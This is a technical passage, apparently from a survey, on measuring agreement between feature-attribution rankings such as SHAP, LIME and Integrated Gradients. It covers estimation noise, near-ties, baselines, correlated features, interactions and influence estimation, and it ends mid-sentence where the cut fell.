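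The correction matters most when lists differ in length. Krishna and colleagues compared five features out of seven on COMPAS, so the chance level of feature agreement there is .71. For their news texts, they compared 11 words out of about 44, so the chance level is .25. The plain gradient and Gradient × Input have an agreement of .61 on the news texts, which becomes .48 after correction, but the same .61 on COMPAS would be worse than chance.

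On the corrected scale, exactly opposite rankings of seven words score −.42 at $p = 0.9$ and −.31 at $p = 0.5$, so negative values aren't comparable across values of $p$. The correction that Lombardo proposed for weighted correlations avoids this by keeping both −1 and 1 fixed. A straight line can't keep both ends fixed and also move the average to zero, so the correction uses two quadratic curves that meet at the average. Fitting them requires the average and spread of the coefficient over random rankings, which Lombardo estimates by simulation for lists of more than ten items.

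Lombardo's film example shows how much the correction can change a score. Moving the last film to first place and leaving the rest in order gives an ordinary Spearman's rho of 0.996. A steeply weighted version gives −0.02, which looks like no relationship, and the correction raises it to 0.61. For a random ranking of the films, the same weighted version gives −0.72 before correction and −0.14 after. The corrected value isn't zero because the correction sets only the average over all random rankings to zero.

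Exceeding chance is also a low standard, since the agreement may come from a property of the data that has little to do with the model. When Biccari and colleagues ranked 72 measurements without using the model, the top six still had an overlap of about .33 with GradientExplainer's top six, four times the chance level of .08.

### How noise reorders the tail

Many attribution methods rely on random sampling. LIME deletes random words, and most implementations of SHAP evaluate only some of the possible combinations of features. Each score is therefore an estimate that changes slightly between runs.

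Suppose the true scores of two features differ by .01, and each run estimates each score with a standard deviation of .02. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of $.02\sqrt{2}$, or .028. A run puts the two features in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-.01/.028) = .36$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of $2 \times .36 \times .64$, or about 46%. That is nearly a coin toss. Larger gaps are much safer:

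| True difference | One run has the wrong order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| .01 | 36% | 46% |
| .02 | 24% | 36% |
| .05 | 4% | 7% |
| .10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Noise changes the order of features when the gaps between their scores are small relative to the noise. In most rankings the gaps are large at the top and tiny lower down, where many features have scores near zero. If 169 words of a film review have scores between 0 and .05, neighbouring scores are about .0003 apart on average, and with this much noise their order is practically random. The same noise would also reorder the top of a list if the highest scores were close together.

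If A's scores for the seven words were the true ones and each run had this much noise, two runs of A would have an average tau of about 0.54. "Great" would be first every time, and all the disagreement would come from the other six words. A tau of 0.54 between two different methods would therefore not by itself show that the methods differ, since noise alone could produce it.

However, noise doesn't easily explain the tau of −0.43 between A and B. Even if both methods ordered the six minor words at random, one list would be the exact reverse of the other only once in 720 times, so the reversal suggests a systematic difference.

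Classical test theory gives a formula for how much noise limits the correlation between two methods' scores. If reruns of method A correlate at $r_{AA}$, reruns of method B correlate at $r_{BB}$, and the two methods' errors are independent, the expected correlation between the methods is at most $\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}$. With rerun correlations of 0.64 and 1, the limit is 0.80, which is higher than the noisier method's rerun correlation. The formula is only a rough guide for rank statistics, but it supports the view that noise can't explain the near-zero correlation that Biccari and colleagues found between two fairly reproducible methods.

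Petković and colleagues designed a fuzzy Jaccard index to be less sensitive to near-ties. It gives a feature outside the top $k$ partial credit, equal to its score divided by the $k$-th highest score. For the flat list of seven scores from .50 to .44 and its reverse, the ordinary Jaccard similarity of the top three is 0, while the fuzzy version is .94. For A and B, the two values are .20 and .44. The index uses ratios of scores and doesn't account for noise, which has to be measured by rerunning the method. It therefore gives a word scoring .02 only 40% credit against a cutoff of .05, even if reruns regularly swap the two.

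### SHAP compared with itself

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on fixed models and fixed inputs. SHAP has to evaluate the model with some features absent, and usually fills them in from a sample of other rows in the data, called the background. Hwang and colleagues drew five different backgrounds of 100 rows each, a common size in SHAP's tutorials, and compared all ten pairs of runs for each input.

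The experiments used four tabular datasets with 8 to 16 features each: German Credit, a diabetes dataset, census data on income, and Give Me Some Credit, a dataset on loan defaults. They covered five types of model, from decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. Some of the variation came from SHAP's random choice of feature combinations, which the seed didn't fully control, so the results reflect noise from the whole procedure, not only from the background data.

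To decide how much disagreement was a lot, they built two reference models. The one for scores uses a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random. It splits a total of $T = 0.4$ among $n$ features and gives an average share $\rho$ of it to the top $r$ features. Each top feature therefore has an average share $m_i$ of $\rho/r$, and each of the others has $(1-\rho)/(n-r)$. For two independent draws, the expected squared Euclidean distance (the sum of the squared differences in score) is

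$$2T^2 \cdot \frac{1 - \sum_i m_i^2}{1 + \kappa},$$

where a higher $\kappa$ means less random variation. They set $r$ to a third of the features, rounded down, and tried values of $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and of $\kappa$ from 5 to 15.

The reference model for ranks is the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs of items they invert. A ranking's probability is proportional to $\theta^{D}$, where $D$ is the number of inverted pairs. Two draws from the same centre resemble two noisy runs of one method. Hwang and colleagues tried $\theta$ = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. For each statistic, they used the lowest average distance across all the settings as the threshold and counted the pairs of runs whose distance exceeded it.

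The share rounded to 0% for every dataset and model when measured by Euclidean distance. It was much higher on the same runs when measured by the Jaccard distance between the top three features (1 minus the Jaccard similarity). For the FT-Transformer, it was 24% on the income data, 28% on German Credit, 30% on diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. Small changes in score can replace one of the top three features even when the Euclidean distance stays low.

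The two thresholds aren't equally strict. By the formula above, the Euclidean threshold for German Credit is about .13. One applicant's top features changed in every pair of runs, but the highest-scoring feature had a median score of only .055. With scores that small, a complete reshuffle of the explanation could stay below the threshold. The top-three threshold for German Credit is .298, and replacing even one feature gives a Jaccard distance of .50, so any change in the top three exceeds it.

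The percentages from 24% to 49% are how often two runs had different top-three sets. Even at $\theta = 0.3$, two draws from the Mallows model have different top-three sets about 57% of the time, so SHAP was more stable than the reference model on all four datasets. Unrelated rankings of eight features would differ 98% of the time. Hwang and colleagues describe the reference models as yardsticks, not statistical tests. For an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan, a 28% chance that another run would give a different set of three reasons is still a serious problem.

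Hwang and colleagues also calculated RBO with $p = 1 - 1/n$. The chance level is then $1 - (1 - 1/n)^n$, or about .65 for 8 to 16 features, which makes scores easier to compare across datasets with different numbers of features. For the decision tree and the two neural networks on Give Me Some Credit, between 23% and 42% of pairs exceeded the RBO threshold.

Noise sometimes changed the top-ranked feature as well. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs, and the five runs didn't all agree on it for 68% of the people in the test set. On German Credit and diabetes, it differed in only 4% and 6% of pairs. This is probably because the scores on Give Me Some Credit are small and close together, even at the top of the list, as they normally are in the tail. Explanations could also be unstable when the prediction was confident. The applicant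 with the .055 score had a predicted probability of 94% of being a bad risk, but no feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. That case was unusual, since the median applicant in the dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four runs.

More computation improves agreement between reruns. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. But even with 100 rows, explaining the 9,000 test inputs once took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU, and measuring rerun agreement multiplies that time by the number of runs.

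Stable results take less computation if the random background is replaced with the centres of 100 clusters found by the K-Means algorithm. This greatly reduced the variation between runs. Hwang and colleagues then compared each explanation with a reference that used the full training data as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, but in only 6% with random backgrounds. The K-Means results were consistent across runs but differed from the reference because changing the background changes the quantity that SHAP is defined to compute. High agreement between reruns is therefore no evidence that a method computes what its user wanted.

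Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with other seeds. This usually changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two smaller datasets, and less on the two larger ones. A retrained model may really rely on different features, so an auditor who wants to measure a method's noise should keep the model fixed.

### How much of the order survives reruns

An auditor can measure how far down a ranking the order is reliable, instead of fixing the number of top features in advance. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) runs a method 50 times on the same input and estimates the distribution of each feature's score. It then calculates a distance between each pair of features, which is 0 when their distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. The ranking is "$k$-stable" if $k$ is the largest number for which every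 pair among the top $k$ features is at least a chosen distance apart, usually .9.

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, whose means are $\Delta$ apart, the distance is

$$\frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}.$$

With a gap of .01 and a standard deviation of .02, agreement is only .33. For agreement to reach .9, the gap has to be about 2.7 standard deviations, or .053 in this example. Two runs would then order the features differently about 6% of the time.

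Conti and colleagues applied this to 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. They tested LIME, SHAP, DiCE (which looks for small input changes that would alter the prediction) and a generator of random scores. On two of the datasets, SHAP had enough samples to be nearly deterministic, so its scores were virtually identical in every run and all its features separated perfectly. On the other two, its less important features overlapped more. Averaged over the inputs, the tail separated less well than the top. In a simulation, narrowing the range of the true importances shortened the stable part of LIME's rankings, as the formula predicts.

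SHAP usually had a longer stable part than LIME. For a random forest, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's on 74% of inputs in a heart disease dataset and 96% in a mobile phone dataset. DiCE did little better than random scores on the phone dataset. These SHAP results differ from those of Hwang and colleagues mostly because the sampling and data differ, so rerun agreement has to be measured for the settings an auditor uses.

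The definition of $k$ is flawed because it compares features only within the top $k$, and not the last of them with the next one down. In the seven-word example, with a standard deviation of .02, A's ranking is 2-stable because "great" and "is" separate almost completely. But "is" and "Rashomon" are only .01 apart, so "Rashomon" would often take second place in a rerun.

A variant that Conti and colleagues call group-based stability avoids this by requiring every feature in the top group to separate from every feature outside it. In the example, only "great" would qualify. A group can qualify even if the order within it is unclear. On a dataset of customers who cancel a service, LIME's top six features formed a separate group for about 60% of inputs, but its top four did so for only about 30%. An auditor comparing methods on that dataset would have better reason to set $k$ at six than at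 four.

Conti and colleagues point out that a method can be perfectly stable by returning the same arbitrary numbers every time. But a faithful method will have a low $k$ if the features really are about equally important.

### One threshold for every statistic

Rerun agreement also determines how large a change in an explanation must be to matter. Before looking for rewordings that alter LIME's explanations, Burger and colleagues compared LIME with itself on unchanged texts. They varied the number of random samples from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of symptoms, 82% for tweets and 71.5% for the much longer film reviews. A similarity of 70% between the explanations of an original film review and a reworded one would be no evidence that the rewording had an effect.

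In their 2024 study, Burger and colleagues tested how the choice of statistic affects such conclusions. They reworded texts in much the same way as before and counted an explanation as changed if its similarity to the original fell to a threshold between 30% and 60%. They chose these thresholds partly because values near 70% approach LIME's own variation. For the descriptions of symptoms, the shares of explanations that counted as changed were:

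| Statistic | Threshold 30% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall's tau" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spearman's footrule | .18 | .92 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard | .06 | .98 | 1.00 |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | .06 | .24 | .24 |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0 | .08 | .28 |
| Jaccard weighted by score | 0 | .02 | .14 |

LIME looks either very fragile or quite robust, depending on the statistic. Burger and colleagues attribute the near-total success under Kendall's tau mostly to LIME's inherent instability and only slightly to the new wording. Their formula probably also contributes, because it counts mismatched positions. The texts average 29 words, and two unrelated orderings of 29 words match in one position on average, which gives a similarity of about 3%.

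Chance levels explain much of the opposite result for RBO at $p = 0.9$. Unrelated rankings of 29 words average .33, so an explanation falls below 30% only if it is less similar to the original than the average random ordering. For a tweet of 11 words, the chance level is .62, and even an exact reversal scores .48. Replacing a word or two lowers these figures somewhat, but it is still unsurprising that none of the tweets fell to the 30% or 40% threshold. The weighted Jaccard similarity is insensitive because a dominant word such as "heartburn" keeps it high as long as that word stays in the explanation.

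Replacing a word also lowers the scores, even if the new word means the same thing. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* gave partial credit when the replacement was a near-synonym. At the 50% threshold, this cut the share of changed explanations from .98 to .08 for the Jaccard similarity and from .92 to 0 for the footrule. The share did not change for RBO at $p = 0.5$.

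A threshold of 50% therefore means different things for these statistics. To compare them fairly, a researcher would rerun LIME on the unchanged texts, calculate each statistic on those reruns, and count an explanation as changed only if it differs from the original by more than, say, 95% of the reruns do.

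## What disagreement in the tail can reveal

Rerunning a method shows how much of its order is noise. Many people assume that the tail is nothing but noise, so that disagreement there can be ignored. That view rests on three premises:

- The order of the low-ranked features would change if someone reran the method.
- A low rank means that the model hardly relied on the feature.
- Features that hardly matter one at a time hardly matter together.

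Each premise holds for some rankings but not others, depending on why the methods disagree. Such disagreement has five main causes, most of which produce recognisable patterns.

### Estimation noise

Noise is the cause of disagreement that best fits the argument, because it makes the order of nearly equal scores almost random. Repeated runs of either method then differ about as much as the two methods differ from each other, and both differences shrink as the methods take more samples.

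Default settings can make this noise very large. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 small neural networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and explained each input ten times. With 25 samples, the default in the software they used, the average distance between two KernelSHAP explanations of the same input was about 83,000. With 50 samples it was 0.45. This is probably because KernelSHAP's regression has one coefficient per feature, and 25 samples can't determine 30 coefficients. The number of samples needed also differed between networks with the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, so a setting that works for one model may not work for another.

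A method can also pass a convergence check while its tail is still noisy. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* attributes the tail divergence between its two SHAP rankings to their different estimation procedures, since both had passed such a check. But both procedures estimate the same values and replace missing columns in the same way, so they should agree with unlimited sampling.

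The stopping check may explain the puzzle. For one of the procedures, the researchers stopped when the scores hardly changed between hourly checkpoints. Each score is a running average, so if one hour of sampling gives an error of $s$, then after $t$ hours the average typically moves by about $s/t$ in an hour, while its remaining error is about $s/\sqrt{t}$. After 25 hours, the remaining error is about five times as large as the last movement. An error of that size is harmless for the top columns, but it could easily reorder columns with nearly equal scores.

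### True near-ties

Sometimes features matter almost equally. Suppose a model's output is $x_1 + .0201x_2 + .0200x_3$, every feature equals 1, and the baseline is 0. An exact method always ranks $x_2$ above $x_3$. If another method uses a baseline of .01 for $x_2$, the score of $x_2$ falls to .0199, and that method always ranks $x_3$ above $x_2$.

Two methods can order a pair of nearly tied features differently even when neither order is random, so rerunning either method would not reveal a problem. Ignoring the order is still right, because replacing either feature with its baseline changes the output by almost the same amount. Near-ties can be identified by choosing the smallest difference in score that would matter and treating anything smaller as a tie. If the disagreement then disappears, near-ties caused it.

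More computation is a poor remedy because random error falls only with the square root of the number of samples. Separating two scores that are .0001 apart takes 10,000 times as many samples as separating two that are .01 apart. In the database study, most methods gave very low scores to the vast majority of columns, so many of the gaps between scores must have been tiny.

Averaging over many inputs can help if it preserves the distances between features. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of each image, averages each region's rank over a dataset, and applies Pearson's r to the averages. Ranking the averages again would put regions with average ranks of 5.1 and 5.2 a full place apart. The paper found similar trends with both methods, but Pearson's r was slightly more stable when regions were nearly tied.

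### Different target quantities

Two methods can also disagree because they measure different things. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) illustrates this with the formula $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus random noise. The features have means of 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4, and $X_3$ is spread evenly between −1 and 2.

Suppose a model has learned this formula exactly, and take an input with the values 0.8, 2.1, 0.5 and 1. The exact scores are:

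| Feature | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | Integrated Gradients, baseline at the means | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | .80 | .80 | .80 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 2.10 | .10 | .10 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | .25 | 0 | −.75 |
| $X_4$ | 1 | 1.00 | .60 | .60 |

The rankings differ even though the calculation involves no sampling and the formula has no interactions. $X_2$ ranks first with a baseline of zero but last by magnitude under SHAP, because its contribution is large compared with zero but hardly larger than it is for a typical input. $X_3$ ranks last with the mean baseline but second under SHAP. The mean baseline method compares $X_3^2$, which is .25 here, with the square of the average $X_3$, which is also .25. SHAP compares it with the average of $X_3^2$ over the data, which is 1.

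A feature may therefore rank low only because it is close to its baseline in this input, even if the model relies on it heavily. The clearest test is to give both methods the same baseline and compare them again. If the software doesn't allow that, an auditor can follow one feature across many inputs. With the two versions of Integrated Gradients, the scores of $X_2$ always differ by 2, and a constant gap like this suggests that the methods use different baselines.

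Koenen and Wright tested how well several methods recover known effects. They generated data from formulas with 12 features, trained neural networks on the data, and correlated each feature's scores with its true contributions over 1,000 test inputs. When they scaled numerical features to a mean of zero, the scores from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the SHAP approximations all correlated strongly with the true contributions. Plain gradients did not, because the gradient of a linear effect is the same for every input. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of the disagreement between methods.

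This is good evidence that baselines can produce much of the disagreement, but it doesn't establish how much of it they produce in real data, because the simulated features were uncorrelated and did not interact, which excluded two other possible causes. The study also varied the strength of the effects, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The scores matched the truth better for strong effects than for weak ones, and the SHAP approximations were generally best at recovering weak and moderate effects. Weak effects may be harder to recover partly because the networks also learn them less accurately, so a method could describe a network correctly and still miss the truth in the data.

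Another simulation used 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether those ten had the ten largest scores for each input. When the effects were linear, plain gradients separated them from the other ten almost perfectly. Methods with a single baseline did clearly worse, probably in part because a relevant feature gets a score near zero when its value is near the baseline.

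Methods with the same baseline can still differ in how they treat interactions. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, consider the model $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, where $X_1$ averages zero and $X_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Take an input with $X_1 = X_2 = 1$. There are three common ways to score $X_1$:

- Reveal only $X_1$ and see how far the prediction moves from its average. The score is 0, because the unknown $X_2$ is as likely to reverse the effect as to preserve it.
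- Hide only $X_1$ and see how far the prediction falls. The score is 3.
- Average over all the orders in which the features can be revealed, as SHAP does. The score is 1.5.

If $X_3$ is 1 and $X_4$ is 0.8, they score 1 and 1.6 when missing features are filled in independently of the known ones. $X_1$ then ties with $X_2$ for last place under the first rule and for first place under the second.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods fill in missing features in the same way, any difference between their exact scores is a weighted sum of interaction effects. Their procedure divides the data into regions where these effects are small. Among inputs with $X_2 = 1$, for example, the model is $3X_1 + X_3 + 2X_4$, and all three rules give $X_1$ a score of 3. If disagreement disappears after such a split, an interaction caused it. But the agreement isn't evidence that the methods are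 right, because the regions were chosen to produce it. The split also narrows the question, since each input is now compared only with others in its region.

### Correlated features

When two features contain much the same information, a method has to decide how to divide the credit between them. Suppose a loan model's output is .3 times income plus .2 times account age, both measured relative to the average. The data also contain the income on the applicant's tax return, which always equals the stated income but which the model ignores. For an applicant with a value of 1 on everything, two versions of SHAP give these scores:

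| Feature | Missing features filled in independently | Missing features filled in to fit the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Income | .30 | .15 |
| Account age | .20 | .20 |
| Income on tax return | 0 | .15 |
| Both income columns together | .30 | .30 |

The versions are called marginal and conditional SHAP. In the conditional version, knowing either income column reveals the other, so whichever comes first gets the credit, and each comes first half the time. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem showing that the two versions can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated. They recommend marginal SHAP as the default for tree-based models on tabular data. Marginal SHAP is the better choice for an auditor who wants to know which columns the model uses, because it gives the unused tax column a score of zero.

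When this is the cause, the scores of individual features differ but the total for the correlated group is similar. This pattern can be harder to see when the correlation is imperfect, because features may then differ in what they reveal about one another. In the example from Herbinger and colleagues, $X_4$ averages 1 when $X_3$ is 1 and −1 when $X_3$ is −1. If only one feature is revealed and the others are filled in with values consistent with it, the score of $X_3$ rises from 1 to 3 and that of $X_4$ from 1.6 to about 2.3. Their order reverses and their total doubles because the method now credits each feature with part of the other's effect.

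Correlation also makes rankings change when someone retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can have three properties at once when equally good models order two features differently:

- It follows the scores of whichever model it explains. (They call this "faithful", though it takes the scores themselves for granted.)
- It stays the same after retraining.
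- It puts every pair of features in order.

The proof considers two models, one that scores feature $j$ above $k$ and another that scores $k$ above $j$. A fixed ranking has to put one feature first, so it contradicts one of the models.

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models made of decision trees on the breast cancer data. Two measures of tumour cells, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and had similar average importance scores of 0.94 and 0.90. Pairs of models disagreed 48% of the time about which of the two was more important. High correlation alone wasn't enough to cause frequent disagreement. The mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but they differ more in importance, and their order changed only 2% of the time.

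Comparing groups gave much more stable results. In simulated data with four groups of five features and a correlation of 0.9 within each group, features from the same group changed order in 48% of comparisons, while features from different groups did so in under 2%.

### What carries over from many models to one

These results concern different trained models, whereas an auditor usually compares two methods on one model. Caraker and colleagues showed why this matters. They reran KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network with different background data, then compared the results with those from 20 retrained networks. They called a pair of features unstable if its order changed in more than 10% of comparisons. Only 11% of pairs were unstable on the fixed network, compared with 87% across the retrained ones. The order of worst perimeter and worst area never changed on the fixed network,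 but changed in 40% of comparisons between networks.

Once the model is fixed, a given method can therefore order two correlated features the same way reliably. If another method reliably gives the opposite order, the auditor should look for a difference in what the two methods compute. The logic of the proof still applies, since no complete ranking can match two methods that order a pair differently. But the two models in the proof describe the data equally well, while two methods may not describe a model equally well.

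In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) rank one feature above another only if all models with sufficiently low error agree, and leave other pairs unordered. In their introductory example, five neural networks predict a quantity that depends equally on $x_1$ and $x_2$, less on $x_3$, and not at all on $x_4$. For one input, four networks score $x_2$ above $x_1$, while the fifth, which has the second-lowest error, scores $x_1$ above $x_2$. Averaging would put $x_2$ first. Their method instead leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unordered, places both above $x_3$, and drops $x_4$ because the networks disagree about its sign.

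The result is a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. It can leave out features that look important in a single model. In a study of house prices, Laberge and colleagues considered all models of a certain type whose error was close to the minimum. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage clearly lowered the price in the best-fitting model, but the sign of this effect varied across models that were nearly as good, so the researchers dropped the feature.

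We can apply the same rule to methods. For the seven words about *Rashomon*, A and B agree only that "great" ranks above the other six, so the partial order has "great" at the top and the other six unordered below it. This partial order is more informative than a tau of −0.43 because it shows which rankings the two methods share.

However, requiring unanimity makes less sense for methods than for models. Laberge and colleagues can exclude bad models by their prediction error, but there is no comparable measure for methods. A method with an unsuitable baseline would remove correct statements from the partial order, and adding a method that ranks features at random would remove about half of the ordered pairs. A partial order is most useful once both methods compute the quantity the auditor wants, with little noise.

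### Small effects that add up

Features with small individual scores can be important in combination. Suppose method C gives one feature a score of 1.0 and a hundred others .02 each, while method D gives the first feature 1.0 and the others zero. The tail then contributes a total of 2.0 under C, twice as much as the head, and nothing under D.

The tail's share of the total score reveals this disagreement, since it is 67% for C and 0% for D. Top-weighted statistics can't detect it. Both methods put the same feature first, and RBO-w is 1 if we treat the hundred equal scores as ties. If tiny errors broke the ties at random, RBO at $p = 0.5$ would average .70 whether C's small scores were .02 or .0002. Statistics that cover the whole list don't help either. Pearson's r is 1 because C's scores are a linear rescaling of D's, and Kendall's tau is 1 if we leave out the tied pairs.

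Real methods can differ in this way when features are redundant. Suppose that in a long film review the word "great" adds 1.0 to the output, and a hundred other words of praise together add 2.0 if at least one of them is present. Hiding one of the hundred changes nothing, so a method that masks one word at a time gives each of them a score of zero. SHAP averages over the orders in which the words can be revealed, and in each order the first of the hundred to appear gets the full 2.0. Each word comes first in one order out of a hundred, so each gets 0.02.

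Gradients can also miss small effects when the function has flattened out. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The output has risen by .993 from its value at zero, but the curve is now almost flat, so the gradient is only .034. Integrated Gradients recovers the full .993. If the tail held a hundred such effects, each a fiftieth of the size, Integrated Gradients would give it a total of about 2.0 and Gradient × Input about .07.

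To find out which method is right, an auditor can remove the whole tail at once, replacing the features with their baseline values. For the film review, the results would be:

| Words of praise removed | Fall predicted by adding SHAP scores | Fall predicted by single masking | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .02 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Removing the words one at a time would have supported the method that misses the effect. If the hundred effects added up, the actual falls would be .02, 1.00 and 2.00, so removing different numbers of features also shows whether some features compensate when others are removed.

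Even when effects add up, the effect of a single removal may be too small to measure. Suppose the replacement values are random and make the output vary with a standard deviation of .05. An auditor would have to repeat a removal 100 times to measure one effect of .02 with a standard error of .005, and would need 10,000 removals to measure every effect in the tail separately. Removing the whole tail at once would have a combined effect of 2.0, which would be obvious after a few attempts. Images have the same problem. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that researchers commonly group pixels because removing a single pixel is unlikely to change a prediction meaningfully.

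Removing all the features at once can fail too. If 50 features raise the output by .02 each and 50 lower it by the same amount, removing all of them changes nothing. Removing a random half solves this problem, because that half usually contains unequal numbers of positive and negative effects. Its net effect would typically be about .10, five times the effect of a single feature.

*AtP* (2024) uses random subsets in this way for the internal components of language models. It studies a fast gradient-based estimate of activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input and measures the change in the output. The estimate misses some important components because their attention is saturated, as in the flat curve above, or because positive and negative effects cancel. The paper therefore sets aside the components with high estimates, patches random subsets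 of the rest, and uses the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect. In the film review, random halves would show no effect, so it is safest to remove both the whole tail and random parts of it.

Another option is to recheck only the doubtful items. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags components whose gradient-based estimates look unreliable and corrects those estimates by accounting for how the gradient changes. On three language models, it flagged 7% to 19% of components, and correcting these reduced the median error by 10% to 30%. This takes much less work than correcting every component, but most of the median error remains.

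Removing a group of features has the same weakness as deleting words, since the output may change only because the remaining input is unlike the training data. Replacing the features with values from other real inputs reduces this problem. Retraining the model without the features avoids it, but the retrained model may rely more on the remaining features, so the test no longer describes the original model.

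When features interact, no list of scores can predict the result of every removal. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) analyses outputs that are the product of several features, so removing any one feature has the same effect as removing them all. For up to 20 features, it calculates the lowest possible total error over all possible removals, and conjectures that this error grows exponentially. The fitted curve rises by a factor of about 1.87 with each added feature while the number of subsets doubles, so the average error per subset falls slightly. The scores are still badly wrong for single removals. With 20 features, the scores that minimise total error are roughly 0.1 each, although removing any one feature lowers the output from 1 to 0.

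### An order for the diagnosis

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for investigating disagreement. Researchers first check that both methods explain the same output and that both divide the input into the same features. They then compare the methods' baselines and how each method fills in missing features, and measure each method's error against a run with more computation. They should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches.

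The protocol would prevent many false alarms, but it doesn't explain a disagreement that survives it. An auditor who wants to know the cause can extend it as follows:

1. Match the target quantities. Both methods should explain the same number, since a probability can be saturated where the score behind it is not. They should also use the same units, such as whole words, and the same baseline. Where the methods can't be matched, as with attention rollout and SHAP, the auditor should decide which one answers the question at hand instead of treating the disagreement as an error.

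2. Rerun each method on the same model and input, then repeat this with several times as many samples. If the methods move closer together, noise caused at least part of the disagreement. If each reproduces its own order and the two still differ, the auditor should check whether the differences in score are large enough to matter.

3. Plot the agreement between the methods at every depth, along with each method's agreement with its own reruns and the chance level. If the methods agree with each other about as well as the noisier one agrees with itself, there is little left to explain. If their agreement drops well below both rerun curves after rank 15, for example, the features that entered either list around that rank are the ones to examine. A recovery near the end of the list is forced and means nothing.

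4. Check the correlations between features. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping features whose correlation is above 0.5 in either direction. For methods whose scores add up to the change in the output, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the auditor can add the signed scores within each group and compare the totals. Adding plain gradients would not give a meaningful total. If the groups agree and their members don't, the methods are probably dividing shared credit differently.

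5. Intervene on the model. The auditor removes the whole tail, then random halves of it, then any single feature of special interest, such as a protected characteristic. The replacement values should match the baseline from step 1, because otherwise the test measures something that neither method tried to predict. The method whose summed scores come closer to the actual changes describes the tail better. If neither comes close, the features probably interact, and the auditor should report the effect of the group instead of ranking its members.

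## Agreement on long lists of training documents and model components

Attribution methods also rank training documents and the internal connections of a model, and these lists can have tens of thousands of items. Nearly all the items are in the tail, which makes some statistics useless and others easier to interpret.

If two methods rank 100,000 documents, agree perfectly on the top 100, and order the rest in unrelated ways, Kendall's tau averages 0.002. Tau between two unrelated rankings of this length typically varies by about 0.002 on either side of zero, so it can't distinguish perfect agreement on the top 100 from chance.

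Overlap near the top is more informative when the full list is long, because it rarely happens by chance. Two unrelated top-100 lists share 0.1 documents on average, and about 90% of such pairs share none. The lists can be disjoint, so they avoid the forced overlap that distorted the results for seven words. Even at $p = 0.99$, the chance level of RBO is only about .001.

### Text similarity and influence

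The influence of a training document on a model's response is the amount the response would change if the document had been left out of training. Retraining the model once per document would take far too much compute, so researchers estimate influence from gradients, often as $g_q^\top H^{-1} g_d$, where $g_q$ and $g_d$ are the gradients of the loss on the query and on the document, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Researchers can also trace a response by searching for documents with similar text, which takes much less compute. BM25, a standard search formula, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

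*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 100,000 web documents and six language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Each query was one of 100 prompts, written with the help of a chatbot, together with the model's completion. For OLMo2-1B, estimating the influence of all the documents on one query took about an hour on 16 GPUs.

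For that model, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, about 110 times the chance level. This is far too much overlap to be luck, but the methods may agree only on which documents are on the query's topic. If 1,000 documents were on that topic and each method picked its top 100 from them at random, the lists would still share about 10% of their documents.

A comparison at unequal depths can test this explanation. Instead of asking how many of one method's top 100 are in the other's top 100, we ask how many are in its top 1,000. In general, the agreement of the first $m$ places of ranking A with the first $M$ places of ranking B is

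$$A_{m,M} = \frac{|T_m(A) \cap T_M(B)|}{m}.$$

If both methods ranked the same 1,000 documents first, each one's top 100 would lie entirely within the other's top 1,000. For OLMo2-1B, only about a third did:

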